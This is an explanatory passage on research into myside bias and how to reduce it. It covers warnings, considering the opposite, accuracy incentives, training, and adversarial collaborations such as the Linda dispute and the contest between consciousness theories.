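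Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, without naming a side, made no detectable difference.

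The warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT about their mistaken view, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much answers would have changed without persuasion. If 0.2 points of the 1.20-point change would have happened anyway, the warning removed 34% of the rest. Most of the persuasive effect remained despite a message designed to make people suspicious. The warning's effect did not depend on how much people trusted AI beforehand or how loyal they were to their party.

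People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people defend their side against an opponent. But a careful person might also check a source more closely after learning that it is biased. The warnings could not separate these explanations because they both changed what people knew about the source and set it against their party.

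Outside experiments, people already have opinions about a chatbot when they start using it. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) studied Americans who used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate, and found that how credible they thought its answers were depended mainly on the users themselves. People who did not already accept the scientific consensus had the most to learn from the answers, but they tended to find them less credible than people who did accept it.

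## What individuals can do: considering the opposite, incentives, warnings and training

In the experiments on counter-evidence and discussion, a fact-checker, a fellow student or a chatbot supplied the correction. People trying to correct their own reasoning lack that help, and the accounts of myside bias disagree about what they should do instead. If people settle for their first intuition, they should do better when they stop to think. If Mercier and Sperber's theory is right, thinking longer alone will mostly produce more arguments for the same side, so people need an opponent, or at least an imaginary one. If people reason toward what they want, they need a stronger reason to be right or a smaller stake in the answer. If they already update sensibly, they need only better evidence.

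Lowering someone else's stake in an answer is easier than lowering one's own. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that a conservative may accept climate policies more readily when they are presented as a way to protect God's creation than when they are presented as a response to the limits of capitalism. Most research on debiasing (reducing bias) has instead tested instructions, payments, warnings and training.

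### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) begins with Francis Bacon's observation that people overlook possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, making people think of those possibilities should help more than urging them to be fair. Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by using materials that made it more noticeable.

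In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than being told to be fair did. Babcock and colleagues describe the result as eliminating the bias. The instruction to be fair probably did less because people already think they are being fair, and it does not tell them what to do differently. Kunda had noted that wanting to be right helps people only if they have a better method available.

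Suppose the woman who thinks there is an 80% chance that homework improves exam results reads a study of 40 schools. Pupils at the 20 schools that set homework did no better than pupils at the other 20. She objects that the schools volunteered, so they may not be typical. To consider the opposite, she imagines the same schools and the same method, but with better results for the pupils who had homework. She then asks whether she would still have thought of her objection, and how much it would have bothered her. The schools volunteered in either case, so the flaw is equally serious whatever the study found. She should give it a weight she would accept for either result, then adjust her 80% estimate accordingly.

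In the earlier calculation, her belief should fall from 80% to 53%. If she first lowers her rating of the study because its result surprised her, then uses that rating to update her belief, it falls only to 61%, because she has counted her prior belief twice. Rating the methods before learning the result, as some of Celniker's participants did, prevents this mistake, but people seldom come across evidence in that order.

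Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review other uses of the technique. People were less overconfident about trivia answers after listing reasons why they might be wrong. In another experiment, people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then imagined what someone who disagreed with them would guess. Averaging the two guesses gave a more accurate answer than averaging their own guess with that of an imagined person who agreed. This suggests that imagining an opponent's opinion can help.

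Axt and To describe several explanations of why considering the opposite works. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or become less certain and retreat to the middle. They may also judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. If either of the first two explanations is right, the technique helps people who are too sure of themselves but harms people who had good reason to be sure. Researchers have mostly tested it where they expected people to be biased, which is where a general push toward moderation would look most effective.

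### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In 1997, Babcock and colleagues applied the idea to a dispute. Forty-nine pairs of business students in a negotiation class negotiated the case of the motorcyclist who sued a driver, with points toward their grade at stake. After reading the file, the students in about half the pairs read a note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and then get a worse ruling than they expected. The note asked them to think about the weaknesses in their own case and list them. The other side did not see the list.

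| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Only nine pairs failed to settle in one group and one in the other, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the percentages suggest. The note also told students which way their guesses were likely to be wrong, so they could have adjusted their guesses without thinking about the case. But in an earlier experiment, Babcock and colleagues told disputants about the bias without asking for a list, and this changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled, so the list seems to have mattered.

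In the 1995 experiment, some students read the evidence before learning which side they were on. Real disputants already know their side, but they can still list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock and colleagues proposed that American courts ask for such lists at the meetings judges already hold to encourage settlement. The students were playing a part, however, and a real defendant may have other reasons to refuse a settlement, such as discouraging future claims.

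### Where the technique has failed

A short instruction may not be enough to improve people's judgement. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a 2026 experiment on police investigations, 293 people judged the guilt of a suspect who was innocent. The researchers told some to concentrate on the evidence instead of on a suspect, some to try to prove their own belief wrong, and some to do both. None of these instructions made the judgements more accurate, although most participants passed checks on whether they had taken them in. The researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief, or that the extra mental effort pushed people back onto their intuitions. The litigants had a more definite task, since they had to write down specific weaknesses.

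Considering the opposite also has modest effects on anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later estimates toward it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people saw a high rating of a supplier's past performance. Those who considered the opposite gave somewhat lower scores on some measures (d of about 0.3), but the technique made no detectable difference on others.

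Taking the advice very seriously may also make things worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) with hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once one knows how it turned out. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and judged how likely each outcome had been.

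| Students | Average probability given to the reported outcome, experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told who won, no list | | 58% |
| Told who won, asked for two alternatives | 55% | 54% |
| Told who won, asked for ten alternatives | 76% | 68% |

The students who tried to think of ten alternatives became more convinced that the outcome had been likely. They found the task hard, and Sanna and colleagues think they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. This inference isn't foolish, since alternatives that don't exist are hard to find, but it overlooks that anyone would struggle to list ten. Listing two alternatives did no harm but did not clearly help either, because chance could easily explain the difference between 58% and 54%.

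There are now good reasons to doubt this finding, which depends on the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind rather than by how many they find. Weingarten and Hutchinson's *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2017) pooled results from 142 papers and found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed the same data with more weight on larger studies, and the effect fell to almost nothing. It also reports that a study of 1,323 Americans and a preregistered replication both failed to reproduce the original effect, which concerned how assertive people think they are.

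Sanna's record is another problem. He resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, pointed out odd statistical patterns in his work. According to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*, journals later retracted eight of his papers, including one on how feelings of ease affect judgements of the past. The retractions it names do not include the 2002 paper. The advice to look for a few good counter-reasons and not insist on ten is still harmless, but the evidence that a long list backfires is weak.

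People can also avoid the difficulty by getting the reasons from someone else. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* studied people who had read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. People often keep some of their belief after such a correction. Some participants had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, while others read three written by the researchers. The paper reports that reading the supplied arguments reduced the leftover belief, as did training that made people aware of the bias.

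### Paying people to be right

If wishes cause myside bias, rewarding accuracy should reduce it. But Axt and To find only weak evidence that payment reduces biases in general. Payment helps most when people know how to do a task well but aren't making the effort. It helps little, and can do harm, when they don't know how or are already trying.

Payment has had clearer effects on political questions. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found in 2021 that it reduced the gap between American Democrats and Republicans by about a third on factual questions about subjects such as climate change and unemployment. In 2023 Steve Rathje and colleagues paid Americans for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. Partisan bias in their answers fell by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. People became less accurate when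 the researchers instead paid them to pick out headlines their political allies would like.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, report a larger reduction on a question with little obvious connection to anyone's values. They asked Americans to predict inflation over the following year, first in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and again in March 2025, under a Republican one. Some received a fixed $4 a year later, and others could earn up to $10 for an accurate forecast. The next table shows the forecasts people gave without a reward for accuracy.

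| | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.72% | 11.62% |
| Republicans | 6.02% | −2.12% |

Republicans went from expecting high inflation to expecting prices to fall, while Democrats moved the other way. Offering money for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%, and their average forecasts no longer differed detectably. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the partisan gap is "cheap talk", meaning that people say things they don't believe because they lose nothing by it. Some disagreement remained despite the payments, mostly among people who were pessimistic about the economy.

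A smaller gap between partisans' answers does not by itself show that people changed their minds. Suppose a Democrat asked to predict inflation writes 12% when nothing depends on the answer and 4% when money does. He may have expected 4% all along and written 12% to complain about the president, so the payment only made him more candid. Or he may never have thought about it until the money gave him a reason to work out an answer. He might even believe inflation will be 12% but write 4% because he expects the official figures to be too low. Only in the second case has payment improved his reasoning.

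Rholes and Wabitsch favour the first explanation, but their experiment doesn't clearly separate it from the second. Participants also saw a US central bank forecast and then predicted again. Without payment, Democrats and Republicans seemed to learn from it to different degrees. With payment, this difference largely disappeared because Democrats changed their answers less. People who exaggerate their first answer have further to move when they see a sober forecast, so some of the apparent learning in unpaid surveys may be people taking back an exaggeration.

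An experiment by Florian Zimmermann, published in 2020, is better evidence that payment can affect what people think. People took an intelligence test and received feedback. Good and bad feedback both affected their beliefs straight away, but a month later the effect of bad feedback had faded, and people remembered it less well. Paying people for accuracy reduced this difference. Some people may simply have become more willing to admit what they remembered, but loyalty to a political group could not explain their answers.

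With a prize ten times larger, the debaters' beliefs still favoured the side they had drawn, so payment does not remove every bias of this kind.

Having to explain a decision can also motivate people to be accurate. Axt and To describe an experiment in which groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders, using 16 facts about each applicant. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining how they had decided considered more of the facts, and did so more consistently. Accountability seems to work best when people expect to explain how they reached a decision. If their audience only wants to hear a particular conclusion, they have a reason to argue for it.

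### Why a warning may only help people see bias in others

People who read about myside bias may well see it in others more than in themselves. Emily Pronin and colleagues named this tendency the bias blind spot in 2002, after finding that people thought they were less susceptible to a series of biases than the average American or their classmates. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

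In two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) also found that people see themselves as less biased than others (*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*). In the first, people read descriptions of biases and rated how strongly they and the average participant showed each one on a seven-point scale. For confirmation bias, their mean rating was 4.16 for themselves and 4.80 for the average participant. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from this blind spot. In an earlier study by Richard West and colleagues, people with higher cognitive ability had larger blind spots, although they were generally no less biased on tasks that tested for the biases. Another team did not find a larger blind spot among such people.

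One explanation for why people miss their own bias is that they judge themselves by looking inward and others by what they do. A man who wonders whether he was unfair to a study searches his mind for an unfair motive and finds only objections to the study. When his neighbour dismisses three unwelcome studies in a row, he notices the pattern. Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" would also hide the bias, since people do not notice the memories and arguments they failed to look for.

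Mandel and colleagues suspect that the questions also produce part of the blind spot. Telling people that a bias is common and then asking about the average participant suggests a high rating for that participant, but not for the person answering. Their data fit this, since 74% of people gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, while only about half rated themselves above it. But questionnaire wording cannot explain the behavior of the litigants whom Babcock and colleagues warned about the bias. They expected it in their opponent, thought themselves immune, and settled no more often than those who were not warned.

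People readily act on a warning about someone else's bias. For example, Americans who read that ChatGPT favoured the other party were then less easily persuaded by it. A warning about one's own bias may work better if it concerns a specific habit and suggests what to do instead. The political scientist Diogo Ferrari tested a warning about party endorsements and summarises the results in *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, from the University at Buffalo. He asked 798 American adults about eight policies, from the minimum wage to obscure budget reforms. Some learned which party supported each policy. Some also read a warning that parties sometimes back policies their own voters would reject if they thought more carefully.

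Among Republicans, the warning reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement by 13.8 percentage points. Among Democrats, it reduced the effect of a Democratic endorsement by 6 points, though the evidence for that change was weaker. The warning did not reduce the effect of endorsements in every condition, but it did make people less confident that they could tell what a policy was about from the party behind it. The abstract, which Lewis (2025) reprints in *Changing Parties*, describes the study as a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the results existed, so Ferrari could not have chosen his hypothesis to fit the favourable results.

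The warning also made it fairly obvious what the researcher hoped to see, and some participants may have answered accordingly. Paying less attention to a party's endorsement isn't always an improvement, either. A voter who knows nothing about a budget reform and usually agrees with one party may do better to follow that party than to guess.

### Training

Training can go further than a warning by letting people make a mistake and then showing it to them. In experiments that Carey Morewedge and colleagues published in 2015, some people played a computer game designed to bring out particular biases, including confirmation bias. The game gave them feedback on how biased they had been and explained the biases. Others watched an instructional video. Both reduced the biases, the game more than the video, and some of the reduction lasted at least two months.

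These tests resembled the training, so they don't show whether people would think to use it in a real decision that nobody had labelled as a test of bias. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this in 2019 with 290 graduate students in professional programmes. The students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing that it measured confirmation bias. Some had already done the training and others had not, depending on their course timetable. The trained students were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the hypothesis the case suggested. This is the most encouraging evidence for training, though it comes from a single case in which the students had no loyalty to either answer, and assignment by timetable is not quite as good as random assignment.

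Other research on whether training transfers is less encouraging. Axt and To point out that weather forecasters are very accurate about the chance of rain, which they predict every day, soon learning whether it rained. Yet on general knowledge questions, one group of forecasters was more overconfident than university students. In another study, professional philosophers' moral judgements were affected by the order of the questions as much as other people's were.

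*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* describes a 2015 study of training to reduce ten biases, which did not include myside bias. In the study, 100 Hungarian students spent three hours learning about biases and practising recognising the same error in different situations, while 54 others had no training. When the researchers tested the students again four weeks later, the practice had helped only on problems involving statistical principles, such as the unreliability of small samples.

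In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only a dozen or so studies that had tested whether the benefits of such training last or carry over to new situations. They concluded there was too little evidence that the training improves decisions in real life. One reason may be that the conditions for learning are hard to meet outside a laboratory. According to Axt and To, people need plenty of practice, a clear standard for a right answer, feedback on the particular task, and a willingness to admit that they need to learn. Someone with a firm view on immigration or the death penalty usually gets no feedback and sees no need to learn.

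### The competing-hypotheses table

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses in the 1970s. The procedure is meant to stop intelligence analysts from searching for support for a favourite explanation. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all doesn't help the analyst choose. The analyst then tries to eliminate explanations, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

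The method also works for everyday questions. Suppose a colleague has not replied to a man's messages for a week, and he fears that he has offended her.

| Evidence | She is offended | She is overworked | Her email is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has not replied for a week | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| She has not replied to two other people either | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| She answered an email to the whole team on Tuesday | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

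He had taken her silence as proof that she was offended, but it fits every explanation equally well. Each of the other two facts conflicts with one explanation, so overwork is the only explanation that fits all three facts. Filling in the table helps him consider how likely each fact would be under every explanation, as Bayes' rule requires, but it is only a rough version of the rule. Every "does not fit" counts the same, however strong the conflict, and the method makes little use of evidence that strongly favours one explanation. It also relies on him to fill in the boxes fairly, and if he is convinced that she is offended, he may decide that the other two people have offended her as well.

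Trials with analysts have been disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people without professional experience of intelligence work. In a 2019 study, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Both trials were small, so they cannot rule out a modest benefit, but agencies had been teaching the method for decades without better evidence.

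### Advice from rationality writers

Outside universities, the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Julia Galef have popularised much of this research, along with exercises of their own. Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) contrasts the soldier, who defends a position, with the scout, who wants an accurate map. In one of its recommended thought experiments, the selective sceptic test, people imagine that a piece of evidence supported the other side and judge how credible they would then find it. This is considering the opposite, so Lord and colleagues' experiments support it, and the limits of those experiments apply to it too.

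Galef also suggests imagining that someone else has just taken over your situation and asking what that person would do. The closest evidence comes from the selective laziness experiments, in which many people rejected their own bad argument when they thought it was someone else's. Galef's exercise may help less, because people doing it still know the situation is their own.

Galef also suggests that people ask themselves whether they would bet on a belief. The experiments with payment support this as a way for people to find out what they really think, since many people's answers change when money depends on them. They give weaker support to the idea that betting corrects the belief itself. A related habit is making predictions and checking how often they come true. The weather forecasters' record shows that this works for the kinds of questions people have practised.

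Yudkowsky warned in a 2007 essay, "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", that someone who learns a list of biases may use it mainly to dismiss other people's arguments. The results on the blind spot make this plausible, but they show only that people see more bias in others than in themselves, not that learning about biases makes them worse at reasoning. In another essay he recommends "leaving a line of retreat", which means imagining in detail how one would cope if an unwelcome claim were true before deciding whether it is. Someone who dreads learning that their business is failing might first work out how they would pay the rent and look for another job. Kunda's theory suggests this remedy, since it reduces the person's stake in the answer before the evidence comes in. Similarly, Bénabou and Tirole's shopkeeper has less reason to deceive herself if the truth would worry her less. Direct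 tests of the exercise are hard to find, so the case for it rests mostly on the theory.

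## Adversarial collaboration and other rules for researchers

Researchers who study bias are prone to it themselves, and they often have more at stake than their participants. A psychologist who has defended a theory for twenty years would like the next experiment to support it. Unlike her participants, she also chooses the test, the analysis and when to stop collecting data.

Each of these choices can help produce a false result. Psychologists usually count a finding as real if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Suppose homework makes no difference to pupils, and a researcher who believes in it runs a study. With a single test, she has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. If she measures three unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one shows an effect, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If she instead checks the data after 50 pupils, stops if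 she has found an effect, and otherwise adds another 50 and checks again, the chance is about 8%. Kunda's theory predicts that she will find a respectable reason for each decision.

Researchers are unlikely to overcome their biases just by intending to be fair. In slides for a 2022 talk to the American Society for Nutrition, the psychologist Cory Clark cites studies in which scientists' prior beliefs and politics affected how they judged research, including their own. Lord and colleagues found that people told to be fair improved less than people who considered the opposite.

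Scientists traditionally rely on critics to catch their mistakes. One team publishes a study, another criticizes it, and the first team replies. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests this should work, since each side looks for flaws the other overlooked. But the argument starts only after each side has collected data using methods it chose, and it can go on for years. The dispute over optimistic updating, for example, began with a 2011 study and remains unsettled.

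### Designing a study with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and run a study together, and agree on the test in advance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did the most to promote the method. Academica's *Adversarial collaborations* says that he and the psychologist Anne Treisman wanted an alternative to "angry science". An *Erratum* (2001) to one of Kahneman's papers acknowledges that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about goal setting, had already run joint experiments with a colleague, Edwin Locke.

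That paper, by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, includes a protocol that Kahneman had drafted and the three of them revised after trying it. Suppose one researcher thinks homework improves exam results and another thinks it does not. They would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They state the disagreement in terms both accept. If one of them means teenagers and the other means six-year-olds, they may not disagree at all.
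2. They appoint an arbiter, a colleague both trust, who settles disputes about the design, collects the data and keeps control of it.
3. Each says what result would change their mind, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret a result they do not expect. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can misremember it later.
4. They design the study together. If one doubts the other's unpublished findings, they include a replication.
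5. They accept that the first study will probably not settle the matter, and each may propose one more.
6. They promise to publish together whatever they find. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter limits its length. If one refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

Allowing another study makes sense because people who dislike a result usually think of a reason the experiment was unfair, and this rule requires them to test it. The protocol also sets deadlines, because "delay is likely to breed discord".

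### The dispute about Linda

Mellers and her colleagues developed this advice during a dispute about a question that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made famous. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most then judged it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky thought people make it because Linda sounds more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

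Later studies asked people how many women like Linda fit each description, with different people judging each one. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" misled participants. Someone who says "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone who is either, so "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean a larger group than bank tellers. In his own experiment with groups of 30 students, the average estimate out of 1,000 women like Linda was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". With the wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125.

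Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that the wording "who are" would remove the effect. Hertwig thought "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" was also clear enough to remove it, but Kahneman did not. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, students also estimated how many of the women were high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed an experiment without an extra category, and Kahneman proposed one with five extra categories, which students ranked before making their estimates.

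| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | Experiment 1 (one extra category) | Experiment 2 (none) | Experiment 3 (five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Wording with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Wording with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Wording with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, all three wordings produced the effect, including "who are", so both men had made a wrong prediction. A similar story about a man called James showed no effect in that experiment. In the second, only "and" produced the effect, as Hertwig had expected. In the third, "and are" produced it again. Nobody had foreseen that the extra categories would matter so much.

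Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, and that the second had come as a complete surprise. Hertwig wrote that ambiguity explained the second experiment well and that it was too early to rule out ambiguity in the others. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes do not judge by resemblance, but they were no closer to agreeing at the end than at the beginning.

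A later replication favoured Kahneman in the dispute over ambiguous wording. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested 1,032 people and found the effect for Linda but no support for the idea that ambiguity caused it. They found no effect for James, so the mistake is less general than the Linda story suggests. Their study was larger than Kahneman's own follow-up, which had only about 40 students in each group.

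### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used about 450,000 responses to a survey that asked yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. He had asked 33,391 employed Americans, on their phones at random moments, to rate how they felt.

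Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, tried to explain how both results could be right. They agreed that Killingsworth's measure was better, but also that the levelling off was real and should appear somewhere in his data. They guessed that it applied only to an unhappy minority and, after allowing for inflation, looked for it at $100,000.

They found that happiness nearly levelled off above $100,000 among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the rate at which happiness rose with income (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally) fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile it fell only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which none of them had expected.

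They also worked out how each earlier study had gone wrong. Well-off people in Kahneman and Deaton's survey gave, on average, nearly the happiest possible answers, so the questions could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers compare this to a dementia test, which most healthy people pass and which therefore does not measure how clever they are. Kahneman and Deaton had thus measured unhappiness, though they called it happiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the levelling off among the least happy people and the faster rise among the happiest roughly cancelled out.

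This is the clearest case of adversaries revising what they had published. Kahneman limited his claim to a fifth of the population at most, and Killingsworth accepted that his straight line hid two curves. The dispute was unusually easy to settle, because both findings could be true of different people and neither man had to abandon his entirely. Deaton took no part. The collaborators used existing data, which Killingsworth analysed himself, and they say they were lucky that the two studies matched so closely. The disputed differences were small. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000.

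### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has championed, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and this broadcast requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its physical basis is probably toward the back of the brain.

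Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate consortium. They set out their predictions in Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, before reporting any results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

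The consortium showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for up to a second and a half. Of these, 120 were in an MRI scanner, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The two sides had agreed in advance which results would count as a pass or a failure. The theorists took no part in collecting or analysing the data, and the analysts tuned their methods on data from a third of the participants before testing those methods on the rest.

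| Question | Integrated information theory's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | The back, with nothing to gain from adding the front | The front as well | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, the back more accurately. The front showed no trace of which particular face or object it was. |
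| How does the activity change over time? | It lasts as long as the picture does | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Information about the type of picture lasted at the back, but information about which way a face was turned did not. The front showed no burst at the end. |
| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and back, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. |

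The missing burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory, because the same areas had responded strongly when the picture appeared. For integrated information theory, it was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back, though the theory's supporters could reply that only 12 electrodes lay in the visual areas that mattered most to this test, compared with 472 at the front. Workspace theorists could point to a second measure of synchrony that gave results closer to their prediction, though the consortium had not planned to rely on it.

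Neither side conceded. Ferrante and colleagues printed a separate response from each side and declined to name a winner, writing that "we invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves". They had also admitted that theorists could change their claims about where in the brain consciousness arises but keep their theory's mathematical core, which the experiment could not test directly. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data, and attributes the uncertainty to the measurements as much as to the theories.

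The dispute had become bitter before the *Nature* article appeared. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes 2023 as a particularly low point. That September, after the consortium had announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiments had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's core ideas. Not everyone else in the field accepted what the two sides had agreed on.

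One participant, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did admit that he had been wrong, but about how fast the science would progress. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* links his concession to the collaboration's results, but losing the bet did not require him to give up integrated information theory, which he supports. The two sides are still working together. In 2026 *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, described plans for similar tests in monkeys and mice. Their team includes Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

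### How far the participants move

Kahneman came to expect adversarial collaboration to change minds very little, and his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* has the epigraph "People don't change their minds." The best survey of participants, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), supports a milder version of this view. Of 29 researchers from 13 projects, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held in some circumstances.

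None of the 29 participants who answered the survey said that the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not shifted position enough. If results favour each side about equally often, roughly half of the participants should be on the losing side. People whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer the survey, and many results were mixed. But Isch and colleagues accept that motivated reasoning may have persisted despite a procedure designed to limit it.

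They asked people to look back, which is a weak way to measure a change of belief, as Lord's capital punishment experiment showed. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recorded beliefs before and after a project on the risks of AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project, which involved 22 people over eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting events. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation by 2100.

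| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved, and many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed. The forecasts date from 2023, and the participants may well think differently now.

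People who change their estimates only slightly may not be biased, because those who already know the opposing arguments should hardly move when they hear them again. The groups also had no experiment to run, and could only look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close just 5% of the gap. But both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, which suggests that the views of people's own side influence them even when they are trying hard to be accurate.

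### Whether it should be routine

Clark, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Keep your enemies close* (2022) that journals should make adversarial collaboration part of peer review. Many psychologists now publish their plans in advance and share their data, but Clark and colleagues think this leaves a large gap, because a researcher can still choose a definition that protects a favourite theory and then follow the plan honestly. An opponent is likely to object to the definition before the study starts.

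The dispute over whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals shows both the strength of this argument and its drawback. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who thought that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are about equal, or that extremists on both sides are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity that researchers had used and dropped every one that any of them considered flawed. The only one left was how far people revise a belief when they see evidence for a claim.

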